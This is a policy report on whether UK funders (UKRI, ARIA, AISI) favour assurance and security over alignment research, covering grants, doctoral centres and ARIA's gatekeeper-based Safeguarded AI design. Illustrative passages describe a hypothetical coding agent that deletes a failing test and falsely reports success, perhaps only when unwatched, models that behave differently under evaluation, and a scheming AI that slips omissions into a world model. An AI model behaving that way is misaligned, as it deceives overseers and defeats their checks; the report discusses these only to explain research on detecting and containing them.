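# Does UK public funding favour assurance and security over alignment research?

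## What is being compared, and who the funders are

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and the AI Security Institute (AISI) provide most of the public funding for AI safety research at UK universities. AI safety loosely means work on preventing harm from AI systems. Much of that work tests whether a system meets its requirements, protects it from attackers, or prepares hospitals and power grids for its failure. Alignment research instead aims to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, including as the systems become more capable, and part of it studies what goals a system pursues.

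The question is whether the three funders draw academics towards testing, proof, security and resilience, and away from alignment. This report has reconstructed that criticism, since no published critique appears to make it against all three bodies together. The question still has some urgency. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), AISI warned the Prime Minister in a November 2026 letter that current safety techniques have significant limitations and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems. People could cite this warning in favour of more alignment grants if they expect alignment research to succeed, or in favour of resilience if they expect it to fail.

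### Overlapping words

Funders use these terms differently, which limits what counting grants can show. Despite its name, the AI Security Institute (AISI) lists alignment among the solutions it works on, along with safeguards and control. UKRI uses the broad heading "responsible and trustworthy AI". In its AI framework, UKRI puts assurance, safety, explainability and the reduction of bias under that heading, and mentions the alignment of AI only once, in the foreword, next to environmental impact, malicious use and regulation. Research under such a broad heading could include a good deal of alignment work or almost none.

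Ministers add to the confusion. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), "AI verification" means checking developers' claims about how they built and tested their systems, which has little to do with mathematical proof. The same announcement treats loss of control, where an autonomous system evades human oversight, as a matter for a cyber security bill. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, gives a single sum of £500 million for testing frontier AI, building AI-powered cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Researchers also mix the terms, often for good reasons. The AI Security Institute (AISI) quotes Shafi Goldwasser, a Berkeley computer scientist who advises an AISI fund, as wanting "provable guarantees of alignment" because AI is an attractive target for attackers.

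### The three funders

UKRI is by far the largest of the three. It dates from 2018 and combines seven research councils with Research England, which funds English universities, and Innovate UK, which supports companies. UKRI says that its budget is more than £9 billion a year and that it provides two-fifths of all public investment in research and innovation. It agrees its objectives with a sponsor department, which was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) when UKRI (2026) published its annual report in July. Later that month the government divided DSIT's functions among other departments, and science and innovation went to the renamed Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST).

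UKRI's money reaches universities by three routes. The first is block grants from Research England, worth at least £2.2 billion a year, which universities spend largely as they see fit. The second is the research councils' open calls, worth £3.3 billion over four years. A call for proposals is a funder's published invitation to apply, and it sets the topics, eligibility and criteria, but in open calls applicants choose their own subject. The third is the Priority Programmes, one of which covers AI, where boards that include government members oversee the choice of investments. The Priority Programmes are therefore UKRI's main way to steer academics towards one kind of safety research. Block grants and open calls may pay for alignment work that appears on no list of AI safety projects.

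ARIA is a smaller agency that funds research that might lead to a breakthrough. It names BIST as its sponsor, but an Act of Parliament gives ARIA a high degree of independence in choosing what to fund. It recruits programme directors in cohorts to develop and launch multi-year programmes, so one director's view of a field can strongly affect what gets funded. ARIA normally chooses recipients by open competition and pays universities the full economic cost of a project, including overheads, partly because some universities are less able than others to subsidise research from other income.

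In 2026, ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, took a senior role at the AI developer Anthropic. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, called holding both roles a clear conflict of interest. Clifford decided to step down on 6 September. The science minister, Chris McDonald (2026), let him stay until 6 November on condition that he kept out of decisions that could favour Anthropic. The conflict has limited bearing on grants because ARIA's board members take no part in choosing which research to fund.

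AISI is a research organisation inside government, with more than 100 technical staff who evaluate advanced models and study their risks. It belonged to DSIT until July 2026 and now answers to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The Cabinet Office's September notice, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), is consistent with this. AISI funds academics through competitive grants. In its Challenge Fund, for example, shortlisted applicants revise their proposals with a member of AISI's staff before the final decision, according to the AI Security Institute's *Grants* page. This gives AISI some influence over a project's content as well as its selection. AISI also runs the Alignment Project, the main public fund for alignment research, whose backers include UKRI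 and ARIA.

For 2025/26 DSIT allocated £8,811 million to UKRI, £184 million to ARIA and £66 million to AISI. These are total budgets. UKRI's budget also pays for vaccines, flood defence research and semiconductors, so its size is almost no guide to how much AI safety research UKRI supports.

### Five kinds of research

Assurance means producing evidence that a system meets stated requirements, through testing, audit, safety cases or proof. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Researchers writing one for a hospital tool that sorts chest X-rays would measure how often it misses a tumour and whether it does worse for some groups of patients, and set out what staff should do when it fails. UKRI's aim of having "validated, assured systems" at work in regulated sectors by 2031 falls under assurance.

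Formal verification is mathematical proof, checked by computer, that a system satisfies a written specification. Suppose a network f reads road signs, and x is a photograph of a stop sign. A team could set a small bound ε and try to prove that

f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ in which no pixel differs from x by more than ε.

The proof covers every altered photograph that the specification allows, whereas a test can only try some of them, even if it tries a million. But the proof covers only what is in the specification. It does not establish that f read the original photograph correctly, or what happens when somebody sticks tape across the sign and changes some pixels by more than ε. Formal verification is strictly a branch of assurance, since proof is one way of producing evidence. It has its own class here because the case for funding it differs from the case for funding audits and tests.

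AI security is protection against attacks on AI systems and against harmful use of them, such as cyber-attacks. One AISI study compared the hacking abilities of open models, whose weights anyone can download, with those of closed models. The best recent open models performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from the six to ten months AISI had measured through most of 2025. The result helps defenders estimate how soon a capability will be outside any one company's control.

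Societal resilience is the ability of institutions and infrastructure to withstand harm from AI, whatever the cause. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre are studying how the state should respond to a serious incident involving AI agents, systems that carry out complex tasks with little supervision. The Cabinet Office expects that such an incident could move faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments have planned for. The work would be useful whether the agents had malfunctioned, followed a criminal's orders or pursued their own aims.

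*Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, from the AI Security Institute, describes one example of alignment research. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's internal numbers during training. Many settings of those numbers can give good results on the training data, and it is hard to predict which one an ordinary optimiser will reach. Silverstein and a colleague designed an alternative, Energy Conserving Descent, whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. The project will test it at a meaningful scale and examine whether this predictability lets developers steer training towards aligned solutions when misaligned ones are simpler.

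### Motivation, interpretability and scheming

Funders often list several lines of alignment research together. Motivational alignment concerns what a system is trying to do, as opposed to limiting the damage it can cause. A system is "trying" to bring about an outcome if its behaviour tends towards that outcome across many situations, whether or not the system is conscious. Interpretability explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Scheming is when an AI system covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend while appearing to comply.

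Developers who want a coding agent to write working software might reward it in training whenever the software passes its tests. If the agent later deleted a failing test and reported success, a researcher in motivational alignment would ask whether training had led it to aim at passing tests instead of working software, and how to train it differently. An interpretability researcher would look for the computations in the network that preceded the deletion. A researcher studying scheming would ask whether the agent deletes tests only when it detects no reviewer. One project can combine all three kinds of research, but they don't always overlap. Interpretability can explain a harmless translation error, and an agent can have the wrong aim without hiding it.

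AI control limits the harm that a possibly misaligned system can do. It counts as alignment research in the broad sense, but not as motivational alignment. The Alignment Project uses a similarly broad definition of its scope, which includes keeping AI "under human oversight and control".

### The sorting rule

The rule used throughout is to class a project by the question it answers, whatever the title of the programme that pays for it. An AI agent that switches lines in and out on a regional power grid could be the subject of all five kinds of research:

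| Class | A question about the grid agent |
|---|---|
| Assurance | What evidence would show a regulator that the agent keeps voltage within the required limits? |
| Formal verification | Can a proof rule out every sequence of inputs that would make it disconnect a hospital? |
| AI security | Can an attacker take it over with a forged message? |
| Societal resilience | If it fails on a winter evening, how long can the region cope? |
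| Alignment | Does it aim at a stable supply, or at a high score on the measures used in training? |

A grant from the Alignment Project shows why the title is a poor guide. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are applying the economics of incentives and information to AI. Part of their project models how a system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time, which comes close to motivational alignment. They also plan to design institutions and "rules of the game" around deployed systems, which could succeed without changing any system's aims. Both parts count as alignment in the broad sense, but counting the whole grant as motivational alignment would overstate the funding for it.

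### Four borderline cases

The road-sign proof counts as formal verification, because the team wants to know whether a network satisfies a specification. A theorem showing that a training method rewards honest answers, even when the model knows more than its judge, would count as alignment. The rule needs care here because formal verification is defined by its method and the other classes by their purpose. Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist at Boston University and another adviser to the Alignment Project, argues that provable guarantees suit problems where a solution must hold up against a system that searches hard for ways around it. Readers who agree may see many proofs as groundwork for alignment, while those who doubt that human intentions can be written as a specification will see the same proofs as ordinary software engineering.

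This report classes explainable AI for doctors as assurance. A typical tool estimates a patient's risk of sepsis and displays the measurements that raised the estimate, so that a doctor can judge whether to rely on it. UKRI also groups explainability with assurance, safety and bias. Some of this work could be called interpretability instead, because some explanation methods examine the network's internal workings and might carry over to larger models. We class a project as interpretability if its main question is how the network arrives at its estimate, and as assurance if its main question is whether doctors make better decisions with the display. A grant summary may not show which question the researchers are asking. The choice affects UKRI most, because it names explainable systems as an area of British strength.

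Scalable oversight means methods that help people judge AI work they could not check unaided. It counts as alignment because developers shape a model by rewarding the answers they judge to be good, so a judge who misses errors may train the model to produce convincing errors. Scientist AI, a project run by the non-profit LawZero and funded by the Alignment Project, uses one component to propose hypotheses and another to check them, in language that people can read. LawZero also trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk of deception or hidden agendas, which is a concern about motivation. A sceptic could still class any checker as assurance, and the same method would be assurance if a company used it only to inspect finished work and never to train a model.

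Tests of whether a model deceives its evaluators are the hardest to classify. Researchers might give a model the same task twice, once with signs that it is being tested and once without, and compare its behaviour. Under the rule this is alignment research, specifically research on scheming, because it examines whether the model conceals what it would otherwise do. An auditor could fairly object that the study produces evidence about a requirement, honesty under test, and so fits the definition of assurance exactly. A security official might also claim it, since a model that can fool its evaluators could hide an ability to help with cyber-attacks. The auditor's objection grows stronger as the method matures. Once evaluators run a standard test on every new model before release, they are checking whether that model passes, and the work becomes assurance.

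## UKRI: research council money for trustworthy AI

UKRI's themed programmes steer academics more than its other funding does, because UKRI, or a consortium acting for it, publishes a list of themes and rejects proposals that don't fit. Open competitions steer them least. In *Ian Chapman maps the changes to UKRI’s budget between 2026 and 2030*, UKRI's chief executive promises to back the most novel ideas "in any area of any field". The budget for these competitions rose from £737 million in 2025/26 to £815 million in 2026/27. A proposal on scheming could win some of that money, but it would usually compete with proposals from chemists and engineers, because AI falls mainly to the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC).

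Doctoral centres and fellowships give UKRI moderate influence over what researchers study. Universities propose a theme for a doctoral centre, and once UKRI accepts it, several years of students work within it. Fellows choose their own projects, but UKRI decides who is eligible, and a scheme for physicists who want to use AI will support few alignment researchers.

UKRI is moving money towards programmes that steer research. Its *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation* sets targeted AI investment at £1,584 million over four years. The annual amount more than doubles over that period, while EPSRC's budget for open competitions, which covers all its subjects, hardly changes.

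| Budget line | 2026/27 | 2029/30 |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted AI investment | £244m | £524m |
| EPSRC open competitions, all subjects | £292m | £295m |

The two lines are not strictly comparable, because £452 million of the AI money is for supporting companies and some of the rest pays for work UKRI does on the government's behalf. Even so, a computer scientist applying for a grant in 2030 will find a much larger share of UKRI's money tied to aims set by someone else.

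One of those aims is for UKRI's targeted programmes to attract an average of at least £3 of private money for every £1 of public money. Under UKRI's delivery plan for 2026 to 2027, applicants are to state from the start how much they expect to bring in. The target probably favours assurance and security over alignment, although UKRI does not present it as a rule about safety research. A team that tests self-driving lorries can name companies that would pay for the result, while a team with a theory of how models acquire goals has fewer possible backers, most of them the few firms that train the largest models. The target applies to the whole portfolio, so a single project can fall short of it.

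### Trustworthy Autonomous Systems

UKRI's first large programme in this area began in 2020. UKRI's *New trustworthy autonomous systems projects launched* describes it as a £33 million programme on technology, from software to robots, that makes decisions with varying levels of human control. UKRI reasoned that people will only use such systems if they trust them, so engineers must design and test them to work reliably and to suit their legal, ethical and social setting.

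The programme had a central hub at the University of Southampton and six research groups, called nodes, each with its own theme:

- functionality, at Bristol
- governance and regulation, at Edinburgh
- resilience, at York
- trust, at Heriot-Watt
- verifiability, at Leicester
- security, at Lancaster

Verifiability and security match the reconstructed criticism almost word for word. Resilience matches only in name, because here it refers to autonomous systems rather than society. According to RoboStar (2020), a robotics software group at York, the resilience node set out to develop principles and methods for engineering resilient autonomous systems, which counts as assurance under the sorting rule. Part of the project is close to formal verification, because Ana Cavalcanti contributed a formal notation for writing resilience requirements. The resilience and verifiability nodes received £3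 million each.

Trustworthy Autonomous Systems is therefore the best single example for the view that UKRI favours assurance. Verification and security research mostly takes a system's purpose as given and examines whether the system fulfils it, or whether an attacker can stop it from doing so. None of the six themes names the separate question of whether a system might have learned some other purpose in training, even though UKRI's stated goal, that systems should "function as expected for their purpose", sounds a lot like alignment.

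In 2020, however, UKRI had driverless vehicles, healthcare and connected devices in mind, and the programme's planners had less reason to worry about hidden aims in such systems than funders now have with general-purpose AI agents. The hub's partners also had practical concerns. The University of Southampton's *Southampton based hub to lead UK research on Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2020) lists more than 60 partners, including BAE Systems, Boeing, QinetiQ, Thales, the insurer AXA and the BBC, and describes trust, security and resilience as challenges in the adoption of autonomous systems. Adoption was therefore a reason for this research six years before UKRI had an AI strategy.

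### Responsible AI UK

In June 2023 UKRI awarded £31 million to Responsible AI UK, a consortium led by Gopal Ramchurn, a professor of AI at Southampton. Its job was to fund research into what responsible and trustworthy AI is, how to build it and how it will affect society. It also runs skills programmes and advises policymakers, so not all of the £31 million pays for research.

Its largest grants went to keystone projects. The call for proposals, UKRI's *Responsible AI UK keystone projects*, offered up to £10 million for three to five consortia. Applicants had to address at least one of three themes: AI in organisations and economies, the harms and benefits of AI, and AI law and regulation in an international context. They also needed a mix of technical and non-technical disciplines and a clear route to practical impact. Responsible AI UK would reject work that was too applied and took no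 risks, so the funding was not just for product testing.

An alignment project could have qualified. Under the theme of harms and benefits, the call included AI safety, which it explained as, for example, ensuring that a system "functions as intended" ethically, legally and technically. This is close to the broad definition of alignment. But a group consisting only of machine learning theorists would first have had to recruit lawyers or social scientists, and perhaps change its project to include their work.

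Expressions of interest for the call were due in December 2023, the month after the government hosted an international AI safety summit. Under the theme of law and regulation, UKRI told applicants that the government had recently highlighted longer-term AI safety issues, while short to medium-term risks "remain outstanding". This suggests a division of labour in which other bodies would handle the longer-term issues. It is only one sentence in a long call and applied to one of three themes, but it is the closest UKRI comes in these documents to contrasting present harms with future ones.

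People outside UKRI helped shape the themes. Responsible AI UK drew them from public meetings in London, Cardiff, Belfast and Glasgow, from other roundtables with people working in AI, and from its own strategy group. If academics at those meetings asked for money to study bias, privacy and regulation, the call reflected their existing interests at least as much as it changed them.

Three projects won, with £10.5 million between them, according to UKRI's *£12 million for UK projects to address rapid AI advances*:

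- Marion Oswald at Northumbria University leads a project on AI in law enforcement. AI tools in one part of the justice system produce uncertain results that affect people in another part, and her team is developing a framework to help police and courts understand that uncertainty.
- Maria Liakata at Queen Mary University of London leads work on the limitations of large language models in medicine and law, where judges may already use them to summarise cases.
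- Simone Stumpf at the University of Glasgow leads the development of tools that let people without a background in AI audit systems for bias and invented facts.

Oswald's and Stumpf's projects are mostly assurance, since they help people judge whether a system is fit for use. Liakata's is harder to classify. Stopping a model from inventing medical advice is alignment in the broad sense, because nobody who builds or uses the model wants it to do so, while measuring how often it happens in a clinic is assurance. None of the three is about security or mathematical proof and, as UKRI describes them, none is mainly about the goals a system acquires in training. Responsible AI UK's funding therefore supports only half of the criticism. The programme largely left out motivational alignment, but its biggest grants went to projects for police officers, patients and auditors, groups that a bias towards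 security would not usually be expected to benefit.

### The doctoral centres

King's College London and Imperial College London run the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI, which was part of a £100 million national investment (King's College London, *King's to share in £100 million investment in AI*, 2019). According to King's, the centre considers an AI system safe "when we can provide some assurance about the correctness of its behaviour", which is very nearly a definition of assurance.

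The centre's choice of method narrows the theme further. STAI CDT's *PhD programme*, the centre's guide for applicants, describes a focus on symbolic AI, which represents knowledge in an explicit language. In a symbolic system for a pharmacy, "never dispense these two drugs together" might be a rule that a person can read and a computer can check against every possible prescription. A large language model may behave as if it followed the same rule, but the rule is spread over billions of learned numbers rather than written down. Explicit models therefore suit formal verification very well, but the methods developed for them may not work on the systems that most alignment researchers now worry about.

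Students have nevertheless gone in several directions. STAI CDT's *Training the next generation of experts in methods of safe and trusted AI* reports that Jazon Szabo, who joined in 2019, contributed to a paper on value alignment, or making a system's choices reflect human values. Another student, Elfia Bezou-Vrakatseli, presented work on classifying arguments in ethical reasoning. According to STAI CDT news items, Shahin Honarvar built automatic tests for language models that write code, and Richard Willis left for a postdoctoral post on an AISI-funded project about cooperative behaviour. Szabo's paper is alignment research, and Honarvar's tests are assurance. These examples show that the centre's theme left some room for both, but they are too few to show how most students spent their time.

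UKRI's next round was larger. It invited 32 teams to submit full proposals (UKRI, 2023), then gave £117 million to 12 centres at 16 universities, an average of just under £10 million per centre. One winner was York's proposed centre in "Lifelong Safety Assurance of AI-enabled Autonomous Systems". York was already working on assurance before it won this money. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Doctoral training centre for next generation of safe AI experts*, the centre grew out of the university's Assuring Autonomy International Programme, which a charity had paid for.

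Edinburgh's centre in dependable and deployable AI for robotics has a similar history. Its co-director, Subramanian Ramamoorthy, had led the governance and regulation node of Trustworthy Autonomous Systems. In the University of Edinburgh School of Informatics' *UKRI announces funding for three new CDTs in artificial intelligence*, Ramamoorthy says graduates will address the safety and dependability problems of the centre's external partners. At both universities UKRI expanded an existing specialism, so it is harder to say that its money changed what anyone researched. The money could still affect what new students research, since they are more likely to find a funded place in assurance than in a field that has no centre.

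Work on a theme can also continue after the grant ends. King's College London now has its own doctoral programme in safe, trusted and responsible AI, which it describes on its *STaR-AI* page as building on the success of the UKRI centre.

Most of the other 2023 centres have little to do with safety of any kind. Their subjects include healthcare, agriculture and environmental sustainability. UKRI's centres are therefore more likely to draw students away from both alignment and assurance, towards useful applications of AI, than to draw them from alignment to assurance.

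### The 2026 framework

UKRI published its first AI strategy on 19 February 2026, according to DSIT's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* (2026). The headline sum of £1.6 billion is the budget figure of £1,584 million, rounded up. The strategy has six priority areas: developing the technology, using AI in research, skills, adoption and growth, responsible and trustworthy AI, and data and computing. UKRI does not divide the money among them, so the strategy does not show how much will go to trustworthy AI.

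UKRI gives several reasons for its choices. The first is growth, and the foreword promises that the investment will "provide the foundations for AI driven growth". A closely related reason is adoption. UKRI plans to "de‑risk adoption" by coordinating with regulators and paying for places to test systems. For regulated sectors, it wants single programmes that bring together researchers, regulators and the organisations that will use AI. UKRI also cites national security, arguing that assured AI strengthens defence, and it will work with the security agencies to speed up the use of assured AI in "infrastructure protection, intelligence and cyber defence".

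In each of these reasons, safety research helps somebody to use AI. A hospital trust that wants to buy a diagnostic tool needs evidence that the tool works, and so does the regulator that must approve it. UKRI thus has a direct reason to fund assurance. The reasons for alignment research are less direct, particularly when it deals with systems more capable than any now on sale, because no hospital needs the results yet. UKRI mentions alignment only once, when it recognises a duty to see that AI is deployed safely, and that duty still concerns deployment.

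The framework's vocabulary fits this reading:

| Word | Times used |
|---|---|
| Alignment | 1 |
| Interpretability | 0 |
| Assured or assurance | 6 |
| Explainable or explainability | 3 |
| Adoption | 8 |

UKRI also uses "align" or "aligned" four times, always about matching budgets, programmes or data to its plans, so a search that ignored context would count five references to alignment instead of one.

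These counts are reasonable evidence of what UKRI wants universities, companies and ministers to notice. Applicants read such documents closely, and some will borrow the language. But the counts are poor evidence of where money goes, and they are so small that rewriting one paragraph could change the ranking. In 2023, UKRI listed "interpretability" with privacy and fairness among the qualities that businesses might assess with new tools, but that money went to feasibility studies in companies and had little to do with explaining how large models work. Six months after the framework came out, UKRI opened a call that welcomed interpretability research in the strict sense, despite the zero in the table.

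UKRI ended the framework by promising a delivery plan "shortly", but it does not appear to have published a separate one for AI. Its organisation-wide delivery plan for 2026 to 2027 briefly covers the AI strategy and gives examples of what each of the six areas will receive. For responsible and trustworthy AI, the examples are training for small and medium-sized businesses, and studies and international partnerships to help the UK co-lead global standards for "safer, greener AI". Computer Weekly's *UKRI sets out strategy to make UK an AI leader by 2031* also identifies global standards as UKRI's safety objective.

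Neither example is technical research on alignment or assurance. UKRI says the plan lists only examples, but if it were complete, it would suggest that assurance research was almost as neglected as alignment research. The calls UKRI has opened since the spring give a fuller picture.

### Fellowships, new laboratories and a call on explainability

Much of UKRI's recent AI spending goes to people and basic research, which might leave more room for alignment than a programme on trustworthy systems would. In November 2026 UKRI named 20 Turing AI Fellows, who share more than £39 million. Three hold Global Fellowships, which bring leading AI researchers to the UK. The other 17 are experts in different disciplines who will use AI in their own work. For example, Thiago Sogo Bezerra at King's College London will use it to improve measurements of neutrinos, and Neil Cummins at the London School of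 Economics will use it to study more than a million handwritten wills.

Jocelyn Monroe's fellowship at Oxford is closer to safety. Monroe will use the search for dark matter to develop more trustworthy AI for identifying extremely rare events. This work belongs with assurance because it addresses reliability. Almost everything a dark matter detector records is background noise, and the AI must not classify that noise as a discovery. Alison Noble's earlier fellowship at Oxford, in 2023, included work on AI that explains its decisions about medical images. Like other explainable AI for doctors, it probably counts as assurance.

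The scheme's design is enough to explain most of this. UKRI reserved 17 of the 20 places for people who would bring AI to another field, and an alignment researcher in a computer science department would not qualify for those. The fellowships are therefore weak evidence that UKRI favours assurance over alignment, but fairly good evidence that it favours using AI over studying its safety.

The largest new investment in basic AI research is a pair of laboratories, which UKRI announced in June 2026. They will share up to £60 million from EPSRC, whereas UKRI had originally planned one laboratory and £40 million. DSIT's *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper, more reliable* (2026) adds that the funding covers six years and comes with computing power worth tens of millions of pounds more. Each laboratory will initially receive about £8 million, and the rest depends on an assessment in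 autumn 2026.

University College London leads the Science of Fundamental AI Research (SOFAIR) Lab, whose researchers will look for new designs for open-source models that run on widely available hardware. Its director, David Barber, says current systems still have basic problems such as inaccurate answers, and that open British models would reduce dependence on a few suppliers. The University of Oxford leads the British Open-ended Learning and Discovery (BOLD) Lab, which will work on new learning algorithms, human-centred AI and robots. In *Imperial joins Oxford and UCL in BOLD*, Ruth Ntumba describes tools that go beyond large language models and could be useful in engineering, healthcare and science.

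Both laboratories fall mostly outside the five kinds of safety research, because they are meant to work out how to build better and cheaper AI in Britain. The ministers and officials who announced them talked about cost, adoption and national independence. On a generous reading, some of BOLD's work could count as alignment, since the laboratory will design new ways for systems to learn, and what a system learns to aim at depends on how it learns. Jakob Foerster, who leads BOLD, hopes to find ways of building AI that are "more efficient, more open and better aligned with human needs", but alignment comes third in that list. It would be a mistake to count UKRI's £60 million as alignment funding on the basis of one phrase, or to count it as assurance funding.

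The best counter-evidence, apart from UKRI's contribution to the Alignment Project, is a call on explainable AI that opened on 11 August 2026. UKRI's *Next generation artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) offered £12.05 million for "speculative and high-risk fundamental research" into the explainability of future systems, enough for 20 projects at the maximum award of £602,500. For comparison, a UKRI call that opened in September to encourage the use of AI in science and engineering offered £5 million in total and at most £250,000 for a one-year project.

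The call also covered more than explanations for doctors and loan officers. According to the *Next generation artificial intelligence* page on the grants listing site World Wide, UKRI welcomed mechanistic interpretability, which studies a network's internal computations. Researchers could use such methods to check whether a model's explanation of its reasoning matches how it actually reasons. UKRI did not require a product and wanted speculative ideas about future systems, so an academic interested in scheming would have needed to change a proposal very little to fit the call.

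It is uncertain how much of the £12.05 million will support such work. UKRI suggested mechanistic interpretability as one of several approaches. Assurance researchers could just as well propose the others, which included measuring how uncertain a system is about its answers and building systems that have to be explainable from the start. Applications closed on 20 October, and the split will depend on which proposals the reviewers preferred. Even if every award went to interpretability, the total would be less than 1 per cent of UKRI's targeted AI budget, though it would exceed what Responsible AI UK gave to its three keystone projects.

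## ARIA: from guaranteed-safe AI to verified software

While UKRI spreads its AI money over dozens of subjects, ARIA put £59 million over four years into a single approach to safety through its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme's first director, David Dalrymple, argued in ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) that mathematics could give advanced AI the kind of safety assurances people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation. ARIA has since cancelled the programme's largest planned grant, and its newest awards go to teams that protect software against hackers.

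### The gatekeeper design

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) defines the three parts the idea rests on. A world model is a mathematical description of how an AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification sets out which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

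Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's original thesis, turned these parts into a procedure:

1. Experts in a field, such as power engineers, build the world model with help from AI and audit the result.
2. The people affected help to decide how much risk is acceptable, and the experts write that limit into the specification.
3. A powerful AI proposes a plan, or a complete controller, together with a proof that it stays within the limit.
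4. A "gatekeeper" checks the proof and allows the plan only if the proof is valid. Otherwise a backup controller with stronger guarantees and lower performance takes over.

The fourth step is practical because a proof that takes enormous effort to find can take very little to check. The checker can therefore be a program small enough for people to understand and verify by hand.

Balancing the electricity grid was one of ARIA's main examples, partly because it cost Britain £7 billion in 2022/23. A much smaller case is enough to show how the steps fit together. Suppose an AI controls a battery that serves one town. Two power lines supply the town, each carrying up to 60 megawatts, and the battery can add 40 megawatts for an hour. The world model makes two assumptions about the next hour. Demand will not exceed 100 megawatts, and each line has at most a 1 in 100 chance of failing, independently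 of the other. The specification limits the risk of a blackout:

P(blackout in the next hour) ≤ 0.001, for every level of demand up to 100 megawatts.

Electricity prices are high, so the AI first proposes to sell the battery's charge. If the battery is empty, losing either line could leave the town short of power. The chance of losing at least one line is as high as 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199, or about 2 per cent. That is roughly twenty times the limit, so no valid proof exists and the gatekeeper rejects the plan.

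The AI then proposes to keep the battery full. If one line fails, the other line and the battery supply 60 + 40 = 100 megawatts, which is enough. A blackout now requires both lines to fail, and the chance of that is at most 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, a tenth of the limit. The gatekeeper checks this short argument and approves the plan.

The example contains both kinds of uncertainty that ARIA wanted its modelling language to express. Line failures have a probability, while demand has only a range, and the proof must hold for every demand level in that range. Dalrymple's own sample specification was subtler than a limit on blackouts because it capped the chance that the AI would harm someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing.

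Real grids have thousands of parts, and a neural network might control the whole grid, so the proofs would be far longer and perhaps impossible to find. Dalrymple allowed for this by accepting some weaker guarantees, such as a risk estimate that provably approaches the right answer with more computation. "Guaranteed safe" therefore covered a range of standards, and only the strictest required a proof in the ordinary sense.

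### Safety without knowing the AI's motives

Dalrymple started from the weakness of testing. Evaluators who find no problem have learned little about the questions they did not ask, or about what happens when users build the model into a larger system. Dalrymple cited work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues on language models whose deceptive behaviour persisted through safety training. Tests are least reliable for such models, because they may behave well during the test.

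A proof avoids this problem because its validity does not depend on who wrote it or why. In the town, an AI with the secret goal of causing a blackout could still propose selling the battery's charge, but it could not supply a valid proof that the sale was safe. Dalrymple wanted "black-box advanced AI systems" to search for proofs without anyone having to trust them. If the scheme worked, engineers could safely use a misaligned AI for some tasks without first finding out its goals.

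The AI's motives could still matter in two ways. First, Dalrymple also wanted AI to help write the world model, and a scheming AI might leave something out, then propose a plan whose proof was valid only because of the omission. His defence was to have teams of people audit every model, so the modelling language had to be readable. Second, an AI could choose a plan that passes but has a bad effect nobody thought to forbid. The design therefore depends less on understanding the AI and more on describing the world accurately.

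Beyond safe grids, Dalrymple hoped that governments and companies would agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees, until such systems had made society resilient enough to withstand "rogue AIs". In his simple game-theory model, the players could rationally agree to this if the work took less than 15 years and the restricted AI yielded more than 5 per cent of the economic value of unrestricted AI. He thought people currently expected about 30 years and 3 per cent, and a successful programme might change those expectations to 13 years and 6 per cent. These figures are rough assumptions, but the need to change people's expectations explains why ARIA cared so much about demonstrations with commercial value.

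### Where the money was to go

Dalrymple divided the programme into technical areas, and ARIA opened calls for them at different times. The first call, for theory, offered £3.5 million. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a funding notice from early 2025, put the software platform at £14.2 million. The machine-learning strand was to receive £18 million, nearly a third of the programme's budget.

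| Original area | What ARIA planned to fund | Planned size | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | Languages for world models, specifications and proofs | £3.5m | 22 projects |
| Software platform | Proof-checking software and tools for the people using it | £14.2m | Continued, with a wider scope |
| Social questions | Ways to decide which risks are acceptable | 2 to 4 teams | 6 teams |
| Machine learning | AI that builds models, finds proofs and meets specifications | £18m | Cancelled in November 2025 |
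| Applications | Trials in fields such as energy and medicine | 2 to 4 full teams after a wider first phase | 9 first-phase teams, then a switch to cybersecurity |

Universities did best in the theory part of the programme. Of the 22 theory projects listed on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* project page, 13 have a leader at a British university. Alessandro Abate at Oxford works on formal certification of AI agents, and Radu Calinescu at York is developing a framework for modelling and verifying systems that involve chance. Several others work in category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics that ARIA hopes to use to combine different kinds of model.

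In one of the more concrete projects, Mirco Giacobbe at Birmingham studies supermartingale certificates. A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected value never rises as a system runs. Suppose engineers find one for a power grid that is never negative, starts at 1 and would have to reach at least 1,000 before a blackout. The chance of a blackout ever happening is then at most 1 in 1,000. A checker only has to confirm that the quantity has these properties, so the engineers don't need to simulate every possible future of the grid.

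ARIA chose six teams for the social strand, which was smaller but unusually broad. Markus Brill, who leads one of them at Warwick, is using the theory of voting and collective choice to combine people's different preferences about safety. Giacobbe and Pascal Berrang at Birmingham joined a German colleague to study how an organisation could verify an AI system's safety without seeing private information. University of Oxford researchers led two of the nine teams in the first phase of the applications strand, according to *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

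The £18 million award was different because ARIA intended it for one non-profit body with strong governance and security. Dalrymple argued that a reliable method for making AI satisfy any specification would also help people with harmful specifications, so the winner would have to guard its results closely. An ordinary university department would probably have struggled to meet those terms.

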